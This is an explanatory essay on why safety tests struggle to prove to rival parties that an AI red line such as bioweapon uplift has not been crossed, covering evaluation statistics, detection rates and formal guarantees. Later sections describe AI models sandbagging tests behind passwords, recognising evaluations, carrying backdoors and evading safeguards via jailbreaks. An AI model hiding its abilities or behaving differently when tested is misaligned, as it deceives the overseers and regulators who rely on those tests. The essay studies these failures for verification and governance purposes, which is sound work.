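# Why safety tests struggle to prove to outsiders that an AI red line has not been crossed unless secrets are shared

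## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI red line is a limit that several parties have agreed not to cross. It can concern what an AI system does, what it is able to do, or how its developer builds it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models look for dangerous abilities mainly through tests, in which they grade a model's work on set tasks or pay skilled people to attack it. Developers use the results to make their own decisions, such as whether to release a model. The results are harder to use in an agreement among parties who distrust one another, because the other parties also have to believe them.

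One line of argument holds that test results usually cannot persuade a distrustful outsider that an AI system has not crossed a red line unless the developer also discloses material it has good reason to keep secret. A mathematical proof of safety might persuade with less disclosure, since outsiders can check a proof without trusting its author. The argument has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

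### Two developers and one limit

Suppose that A and B, the leading AI developers in two rival countries, agree that none of their models may give a user more than a stated amount of help with biological weapons. They might define the limit as how much better people without training in biology may score on a set of planning tasks with the model than with a search engine. Some months later, A announces that its newest model stays under the limit. What could convince B that this is true?

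Here A is the prover, the party that claims its system has not crossed the red line. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to believe the prover. B is a relying party, and so are B's government, regulators and the public in both countries. The roles reverse when B has a new model of its own.

The case is invented but plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives as one example a rule that developers must test future models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The paper also explains why B cannot protect itself just by restricting its own models. If A's model helps a terrorist group to obtain such a weapon, B has given something up for very little protection. Rival states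 may therefore refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that others do the same. Companies within one country face a milder version of this problem. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, ask how a developer could verify that its competitors follow best practices and do not cut corners to get ahead.

### What A can offer

An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do, or tends to do, on a chosen set of tasks. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the basic design. The evaluator takes a finite set of questions, samples the model's answers, estimates how often they are unsafe, and clears the model if the rate is no higher than a chosen threshold. An evaluator might write four hundred questions, covering the steps from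 choosing an organism to producing it, and have biologists grade the answers.

Red teaming is a search, by skilled people or by programs, for inputs and conditions that make a system fail or misbehave. A would hire virologists and people practised at getting around models' safeguards, and give them some weeks. This test is harder to pass, since in Dalrymple's description a single unsafe output is enough to hold the model back. But it has no fixed list of questions, and the result depends heavily on the ingenuity of the people A hires. If neither exercise finds that the model has crossed the red line, A has a clean result.

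A formal guarantee is a mathematically derived statement that a system meets a written specification, under stated assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such guarantees from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to. A's guarantee might be that, whatever anyone types, the chance that the model's answers contribute to a weapon stays below a given figure, provided the world model is right.

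That sentence is easy to write in English but very hard to write in mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which is difficult to specify because whether advice does harm depends on many different facts about the world. Their closest biological example is a much narrower system that screens requests for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens.

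Evaluations and red teaming cover only what someone thought to try. A formal guarantee is attractive because it covers every input its assumptions allow, but it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Knowing it oneself and showing it to a rival

A can learn a good deal from its own tests. It knows which version of the model its staff tested, how hard they worked to draw out the model's best performance, which questions they dropped and which early results looked bad. A may want good news, but it has little to gain from deceiving itself about a weapon. It can still be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI evaluated it in detail over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

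B has none of this knowledge. B sees only a sentence in an announcement, perhaps with a score, and a developer that had crossed the line and wanted to hide it would publish the same sentence. The announcement by itself therefore gives B hardly any reason to change its mind, even if A is honest and its tests were excellent. B needs evidence that would have looked different if A had cheated.

"Assurance" can mean either that a laboratory has satisfied itself that a claim is true or that it has demonstrated the claim to outsiders, so the two are easily confused. Brundage and colleagues keep them separate in their 2020 report, using "trust" for the confidence that one party gains in another's claims from evidence about those claims. They say that knowing a laboratory has a red team can make its safety claims more trustworthy, at least to the extent that effective methods exist and the laboratory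 demonstrably uses them. Even if a laboratory is satisfied that its red team was good, it must still demonstrate this to outsiders.

Outside auditors have not solved this problem either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company can give. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out material deception by the company, which is what B is worried about. They judge that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

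### The argument in five premises

The argument that leads from A's tests to A's secrets, and then to proofs, runs as follows.

1. Relying parties do not take the prover's word.
2. A clean result counts only so far as the test would have caught a crossing.
3. Judging whether it would have done so requires details of the model, the test and the conditions.
4. Those details are sensitive: their release would cost the prover commercially, weaken security or help someone to cause harm.
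5. A relying party can check a proof certificate, a record with which a simple program can confirm a formal guarantee, with less trust and less disclosure.

Premises 1 to 4 are meant to show that A can use tests to convince B only if A shares secrets. Premise 5 adds that proof is a less burdensome way to convince B.

Suppose A reports that its model failed nearly all of the four hundred questions. The model might still be able to help a weapon-maker. The questions may have dealt with the wrong stages of the work, or the testers may have used a version trained to refuse such requests, even though a little further training would remove the refusals. B cannot rule out these possibilities without seeing the questions, the version of the model and what the testers did with it. But the questions, if well chosen, may outline what a weapons programme has to know, and the workings of the model are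 what A's competitors would most like to have.

The argument as stated is not valid, because premise 3 requires only that somebody have the details, while the conclusion requires that the relying party obtain them. The conclusion follows only if no person or machine can examine the details on B's behalf and report only the verdict. An auditor whom both sides trust would make that assumption false, and a machine might too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of a mutually trusted AI system that runs the evaluations and reveals only whether the claim holds, though only if AI technology develops favourably. The argument is therefore strongest where no go-between is available, and two rivals may well have trouble agreeing on one.

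Premise 5 also needs care because it claims that a certificate requires both less trust and less disclosure. The first claim is true almost by definition, but the second does not follow from it. A proof about a neural network applies to that particular network, so whoever checks the proof may need access to the network.

### Where the premises come from

The contrast between tests and guarantees, in its current form, comes largely from two 2024 texts that Dalrymple worked on. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that testing and red teaming find real examples of unsafe behaviour, which a developer can then fix, but they deny that finding none amounts to a rigorous, quantified guarantee. A red team can miss serious faults. In the extreme case, someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and used cryptography to make it hard to detect for anyone who does not know the trigger.

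Tests can yield some numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But the figure may no longer hold if conditions change, and human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An AI system that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks the assumption of unchanged conditions more thoroughly. Formal guarantees also rest on assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every safety strategy does, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that a regulator can dispute them.

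Dalrymple and colleagues argue in the same paper that certificates require minimal trust among parties, because a certificate can show that a system conforms to a specification they can all audit. They draw a comparison with nuclear treaties, several of which states could ratify largely because each side could check that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military ends. In a passage on intellectual property in his thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple goes further and imagines a global platform on which several actors verify certificates from each other's AI systems, as proof that they comply with internationally agreed norms. For that reason, the programme's checking tools were to be open-source. Its machine-learning work, by contrast, was to take place in a secure setting, with strict measures against leaks of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network) and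 even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. A and B would want roughly this combination of open checking tools and closed models.

None of this amounts to premises 3 and 4. The objection to testing in both texts is that nobody can test everything. Whether an outsider must see sensitive details before a test result means anything is a separate question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* comes closest to it by saying that the public cannot oversee important AI systems if developers specify, train and evaluate them by secret procedures. But that point is about democratic control, and B would face the same difficulty even if neither country were a democracy.

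Work on AI audits provides most of the support for those two premises. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that one cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Black-box access means that auditors can only send a system inputs and look at its outputs. Their findings depend heavily on which inputs they choose, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, similarly notes that published reports often contain too little information for third parties to vouch for the quality of the tests.

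Brundage and colleagues make most of these points in their 2026 paper on audits. They find that published information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions apply in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They think outsiders are right to doubt companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries, which is premise 1. They also accept that many of the missing details are legitimately confidential, which is premise 4. But they want independent auditors to have deep, secure access and publish conclusions others can rely on, rather than have companies share their secrets with everyone who doubts them. They therefore reject the assumption that the argument needs in order to be valid.

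Confidentiality can also serve as an excuse. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues calls developers' concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse justifiable, but warns that these concerns can also give developers a motive to evade scrutiny. When A declines to show its questions on security grounds, B cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the questions are dangerous to reveal or A is hiding answers that would count against it.

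How much detail premise 3 requires is open to dispute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which yields concrete evidence of how the actual system would behave in use and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. On that view, B might learn a fair amount by putting its own questions to A's model, without seeing the weights. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. Casper and colleagues partly answer this, reporting that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors and successful attacks on safeguards. These failures matter most if B suspects A of hiding something.

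Premise 5 has drawn the sharpest criticism. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) defends the programme as worth serious investment, without claiming that it will succeed or address every risk from AI. One reader, who had attended the workshop where the original paper took shape and been offered co-authorship, replied that the whole approach was "vaporware". This reader thought it suited closed, well-understood domains but did not extend to natural language, and called the idea that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible". Another reader thought the charge unfair to a proposal less than a year old, but conceded that compelling demonstrations did not yet exist. The objection about natural language matters most for A and B, because their agreement limits what a model may tell people in ordinary words.

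## What it means to say that a red line has not been crossed

The evidence A has to show B depends on the kind of limit they have agreed on. It may apply to development, such as a cap on the size of training runs; to behaviour, such as a ban on models copying themselves without approval; or to capability, like their limit on help with biological weapons. The best-known lists of proposed red lines include all three kinds, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to another.

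### Development, behaviour and capability

A developer crosses a red line on development by doing what it forbids, whatever the resulting model is like. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* gives an example from the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors in December 2025. An outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time gained support there, though not full consensus. Testing a finished model does little to show whether its developer followed a rule about training, since a permitted training run and a forbidden one can produce models that give the same answers. The useful evidence is in the data centre's training logs and records of computing use. Participants proposed requiring companies that supply computing power to keep such logs. They also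 recognised that a limit on computing power can lose its value, because once better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing power, a developer can respect the limit and still build the model it was meant to prevent.

A red line on behaviour is crossed if an AI system takes even one prohibited action. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A could show B the logs of what its deployed models have done, which would answer some questions about past behaviour. B presumably cares about future behaviour as well, so A also has to put the model in staged situations where it could misbehave and see whether it does.

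Somebody must first decide which actions would cross the line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, treats self-copying as relatively easy to define and power-seeking as hard. It is unclear, for example, whether giving a persuasive answer or acquiring more computing power for a user's harmless project counts as power-seeking. The article suggests counting any action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. But an assistant that installs a program it needs has also become more capable of achieving its goals, so the definition depends almost entirely on what "substantially" means. Some cases of self-copying are unclear too. The IDAIS wording covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, and an AI agent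 might start further copies of itself under a general permission that nobody wrote with copying in mind.

A model can cross a red line on capability without causing any incident. According to the IDAIS statement, no system should "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model might acquire that ability during training and never use it, so its logs would contain no attacks. The main evidence therefore comes from tests that try to get the model to use the ability. For manipulation, the Athens participants suggested uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with an AI system and what the system achieves by itself. The limit that A and B agreed on for biological weapons requires the same kind of study.

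Small differences in wording determine which kind of red line one has. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign launched at the United Nations. One of its example lines would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. A model that could carry out such an attack, but that its developer never releases, crosses the IDAIS line on cyberattacks but not this one. Red lines on weapons vary in the same way. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists enabling weapons development among forbidden behaviours, and the Athens participants wanted to forbid responses that assist it. The IDAIS scientists wrote that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons, which leaves open whether the model must help somebody or merely be able to.

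The last red line on the IDAIS list affects the evidence for all the others, because it concerns any system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. A model with that ability could pass the tests for weapons and cyberattacks while being dangerous in both respects. Passing either test is therefore weak evidence unless the model has also not crossed the deception line, and a test that the model can recognise is a poor way to check that.

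### Proposals and adopted rules

All of these wordings are proposals. The Global Call, signed by more than 300 prominent people, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. In September 2026 its organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, went further and proposed a line on AI development. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems.

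Governments' binding rules on AI mostly concern how it is used. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring by public bodies and some kinds of manipulation and biometric surveillance. These bans restrict what people do with a system but do not require the system to be incapable of doing it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds its parties but requires compatibility with human rights only in general terms.

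The United States and China have two understandings about military use of AI. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent described the scope once as "any military decisions" and once as "major military actions", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An outsider could not tell from these phrases whether an autonomous strike on a single vehicle would be a breach. Even if the text were clear, it would be hard to verify whether a human in the loop is judging the machine's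 proposals or merely approving them, a difficulty the Athens participants raised.

Other recent texts commit governments to less. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a statement by 22 political leaders in favour of mandatory testing and a possible new UN institution. The statement is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, opens with a common responsibility to build safe and widely available AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same month with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Rival states do not yet appear to have adopted a rule like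 the one between A and B, which limits what a general-purpose model may be able to do.

### Every input, every tool, every later change

Suppose the limit is a gain of 15 points. In A's trial, people without training in biology scored 30 on the planning tasks with a search engine and 38 with the model, a gain of 8, so A announces that the model stays under the limit. But the agreement limits how much help the model can give, and the trial measured only how much it gave these participants with the prompts they wrote and the tools they had.

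The claim that a red line has not been crossed covers untested cases as well as tested ones. Let H(x, t, m) be the help a user gets from input x, with tools t, after someone has made modification m to the model, and let L be the limit. A claims that H(x, t, m) ≤ L for every x, t and m that the agreement covers. B can refute this with a single combination above L, but A cannot prove it by listing combinations because there are too many. A model that recognises 100,000 word fragments can receive 10^500 different messages of a hundred fragments, and varying the tools or modifying the model adds more combinations. Any trial therefore covers only a tiny sample, and how strongly that sample supports A's claim depends partly on statistics.

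For red lines on behaviour, the strict claim that a system will never cross the line is also probably false. According to the OECD.AI article, developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given line. One reason is that nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. The other is that a successful analysis would probably show the model crossing the line. People who deliberately search for jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards, keep finding them, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is not reassuring. The article concludes that developers who cannot make the case should design systems for which they can. But its precedent for such a rule is nuclear power, where operators must show an extraordinarily low probability of failure, which is a weaker requirement than "never". A and B would need to decide whether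 one bad answer, obtained by an expert after months of trying, breaks their agreement.

A true claim can also become false without anyone changing the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new methods of attack and improved scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks) can make an unchanged model's safeguards inadequate. If A tested its model in March and a better laboratory-planning program appeared in June, A's finding covers the model only as people could use it in March. B would want A to date its claim and repeat the tests.

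### How much the word "able" covers

A model that is harmless as it stands may become dangerous after further training. An agreement that counts every possible modification forbids nearly all large models, since a developer with enough data and computing power could teach almost any of them almost anything. But ignoring modifications altogether would clear a model whose refusals disappear after a little retraining. A sensible agreement would treat a model as over the line if someone could get it there with no more than a stated amount of computing power, data and expertise.

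The right budget depends on whom B fears. A terrorist group that reaches the model only through A's website cannot retrain it freely, but anyone with modest equipment can if A publishes the weights. If B worries that A's own government will use the model, the budget should be that of a state with access to A's staff and data centres. Two parties could agree on the words "able to help" while assuming budgets that differ a thousandfold.

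Whether a red line has been crossed can also depend on safeguards. Suppose that A's model can explain how to culture a pathogen, but a filter blocks the explanation before it reaches the user. The model has then crossed a line on capability, but the public system stays within a line on behaviour as long as the filter works. A party that distrusts A has good reason to insist on judging the model without the filter, because A's employees can switch the filter off and a thief who copies the weights does not get it. The argument for judging the system with its filter on is that most users will only ever use that version, and that a limit on the unfiltered model might also rule out systems that are valuable in medicine.

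The IDAIS line on replication has the same ambiguity. Under it, no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A model might know how to copy its weights to another computer and fail only because it has no network access. If the system includes the model's surroundings, A can meet the line with good computer security. Otherwise, A has to show that the model would fail even with network access.

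Two models can also cross a red line together when neither crosses it alone. One might be good at choosing an organism and the other at planning laboratory work, so that each gives a novice 8 points of help but the pair gives 20. Testing each model separately would correctly show that neither crosses the line, but would miss that the pair does. Twenty available models make 190 possible pairs, and the agreement would have to specify whose model is at fault if one from A and one from B cross the line together.

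The difficulty remains whichever baseline A and B choose. If they count only the help a model adds to whatever is already available, including other models, each new release may add little because earlier releases have already made weapons easier to build. The total help available can then grow without any one model crossing the line. Stelling and colleagues see a related danger in the policies of several developers, which measure risk relative to competitors and could let standards weaken collectively. If A and B instead keep a fixed baseline, such as a search engine in a given year, A's model may cross the line because someone else released something that complements it.

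### How developers judge their own thresholds

AI companies already judge whether their models have crossed thresholds that the companies set themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Such a threshold differs from an ordinary red line because a developer may cross it if its safeguards are good enough. An outsider therefore has to judge the safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

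OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra passed such a threshold. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the highest level for cyber capability in its own framework. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said the model had reached that level, and within days it began a limited release. The framework, as the Global Call quotes it, does not forbid a Critical model outright, but requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard.

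The August phrase means that OpenAI lacked reassurance. It gives no probability, and it would fit a model that had shown alarming skill as well as one that OpenAI had not yet tested thoroughly. The September declaration is a positive finding, and one well-documented demonstration can be enough to support it. A rival would also find it easier to believe because it brings the company extra duties, although a reputation for dangerous power can be good advertising. But the label "Critical" does not show which attacks the model managed, how often it succeeded or how well the safeguards hold. It also does not settle whether OpenAI crossed a red line. OpenAI very probably did under the IDAIS wording, but the Global Call's example concerns uncontrolled release, so a release with the most dangerous abilities restricted might be acceptable under it.

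In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true if significant help can fall short of the threshold. To check the verdict, B would need to know how much help Anthropic measured, whom it tested and how much help would have counted as a crossing. Neither statement gives this information. Under the IDAIS wording, which concerns a substantial increase in the ability to design such weapons, the same facts might well count as a crossing.

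This vagueness is common. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, and none scored as high as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases like "as appropriate" leave important decisions open. The study graded only documents, so a company may apply sharper criteria in private, but outsiders have only the published version. Private criteria may not help a court either. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what would count as a violation.

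### A score as the red line

A and B could avoid many of these disputes by defining the red line as a test score. They would agree in advance on the tasks, grading, tools and baseline, and a model would cross the line if people using it scored more than 15 points above the baseline. Nobody would have to interpret "able" or "substantially". A's claim would cover only one trial instead of every possible use of the model, and B could in principle ask to see that trial repeated.

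If the agreement defines the red line as a test score, a model can comply and still be dangerous. It may be dangerous only at stages the tasks leave out, or A may have trained it to fail those tasks and nothing else. Many countries define drunk driving by blood alcohol level, which works tolerably well because a driver can hardly lower the level while staying just as drunk, but a developer can lower a test score and leave the dangerous ability largely intact. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because if A's engineers adjust each new model until it scores below the limit, they will tend to remove the abilities that the tasks measure while others keep growing. The limit can also rule out a model that has only learned a lot of textbook biology.

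A and B could fix some of these problems. They could set the permitted score well below the level they fear, as Stelling and colleagues recommend for companies' own thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. They could also revise the tasks every year, but each revision would reopen the negotiation, and A might suspect B of choosing questions that A's model happens to answer well.

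A better arrangement would keep the prohibition on helping to build weapons and treat the score as evidence of whether A has complied. The OECD.AI article proposes two boundaries for any red line, with case studies to narrow the grey area between them. A system is clearly acceptable below the first boundary and clearly unacceptable above the second. For scores, a gain under 5 points might create a presumption that A has complied, and a gain over 15 points a presumption that it has not. Anything in between would need closer examination. B could also challenge a low score if it had other reasons to suspect A, and A would then have to explain how it got the score.

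## Why a clean test result depends on details outsiders cannot see

One dangerous answer can refute A's claim, but no number of harmless answers can prove it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a model's success on a test sets a lower bound on its abilities, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best the model can do.

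A clean result can still count for something, and B could work out how much if it knew enough about the test.

### A thousand requests and no failure

The easiest case is a fault that turns up at a steady rate. Say that A sends its model 1,000 requests for forbidden help and gets no unsafe answer. If each request independently has a chance p of producing one, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the exact solution:

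p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 30,000 unsafe answers. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses, A would need thirty million clean trials.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. The formula accounts only for the number tested. If A's graders miss half of all unsafe answers, the real bound is 6/n, and B cannot learn this from A's announcement.

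The trials also have to be independent, but test writers often include many variants of the same request. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction for this. If the variants come in families of 25 and answers within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of requests. A's thousand requests then count as roughly 290 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1%.

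Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec's research laboratory, defends tests against the charge that they are nearly worthless. A model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time would get through 520 prompts without a failure in only 0.5% of attempts, so a clean result is good evidence against a fault that common. A model that fails once in a thousand answers would get through 59% of the time, and one that fails once in ten thousand, 95%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Tests of this size provide a fair amount of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and with weapons even a rare failure may be enough to cause harm.

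The bound also depends on the test requests resembling the ones users will send. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those were ordinary queries, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so it is unknown how well the test prompts represent attacks.

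The assumption that requests are drawn at random fails for an adversary, because someone who wants a pathogen sees what the model refuses and rephrases. If one wording in a million works, random sampling will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extracts more information from a sample by estimating the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, and the forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. A could use this method to anticipate unwanted behaviour at scale, but it would offer less protection against an attacker whose queries are unlike any in A's sample.

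### One announcement, two very different tests

B's agreement with A limits an ability of A's model. For abilities, the useful number is the detection probability, d, which is the chance that a test would have found a crossing if there had been one. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm, and B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's model has crossed the line.

In a thousand such cases, 200 models have crossed the line and 800 have not. A test with a detection probability of 0.9 catches 180 of the 200 and misses 20. It gives 820 clean results, 20 of them wrong, so after a clean result the chance of a crossing is 2.4%. A test with a detection probability of 0.3 misses 140. It gives 940 clean results, and the chance of a crossing is still 14.9%. This is Bayes' rule, which for any d gives:

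P(crossed | clean) = 0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

A's announcement reads the same in both cases. What it is worth to B depends on d, which B cannot read off it.

B also cannot estimate d from the average quality of tests in the industry, because d is the chance of detection given that A has crossed the line, and a developer that knows it has crossed will look for a test it can pass. If it can always find one, d is zero and B's estimate should stay at 20%, however good the tests of honest developers are.

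The false alarm rate also affects how much a clean result shows. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 85% of harmless ones, a clean result lowers B's estimate only to 14.3%, about as little as the weak test above. Kaur therefore objects to reports that give only how often an attack succeeded. A method that breaks nearly every model, safe or not, has a high success rate but provides little evidence about whether the tested model is safe.

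Testers can estimate d with a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. They run the same procedure on it and count how often they find the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Kaur also found that nine public disclosures about leading models contained only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

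A single d is itself a simplification, since a test is more likely to catch a flagrant crossing than a slight one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a scale and let r(u) stand for how sensitive the tests are at level u. For a model whose true level is y, above a threshold y*, the chance of detecting the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

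If sensitivity is a constant 0.5 per unit (an invented figure), testers catch a model one unit over the line 39% of the time and a model five units over it 92% of the time. Bova and colleagues concede that these sensitivities will usually be hard to measure accurately.

### Testers who stop too soon

The most common cause of a low detection probability is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers do not get the model to show the most it can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When a team called Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.

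Sometimes letting a model work for longer is enough to change the result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised the limits on how much recent models could read and write during a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (fragments of text). Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. An attacker with one target can easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several repeats of each.

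A test's token budget has a large effect on its headline figures. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about two hours to about fourteen. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a fixed limit understates the abilities of the best models most.

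More computing does not help on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI finds the largest gains where a model can check its own work, as it can by running code. A's result therefore depends on whether planning a laboratory procedure is more like coding or more like answering medical questions, which is hard to say. B would at least want to know the budget and whether scores were still rising when A stopped. AISI says such limits are not yet published consistently.

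Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, testers checking for misuse only need to find more of what a model can do than potential attackers could. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, and A's own government is one of the users B worries about.

### Deliberate underperformance

Weak elicitation is usually an honest mistake. Sandbagging means performing below true ability on a test, whether the model or its developer causes it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held to find out whether testers can spot it. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

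A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing worse on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look as if they did. A blue team of the same size then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without knowing the passwords. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity.

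The blue team classified one of five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of five correctly.

Training was much better at undoing sandbagging than at exposing it. A single correct demonstration of a test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. B may not care about that, because it wants to know what A's model can do, and the score after training is closer to that, whatever held the model back before. But the demonstration had to come from the test task itself, since training on other tasks did not work. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody has a correct example to train on for abilities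 beyond those of any human expert.

Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags to serve its own goals. But the set-up closely matches what B suspects, because the red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, as a malicious developer would. This left no reasoning that would reveal the sandbagging to a tester.

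### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use can behave well only during tests. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes separated test prompts from real ones and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best probe for each model ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

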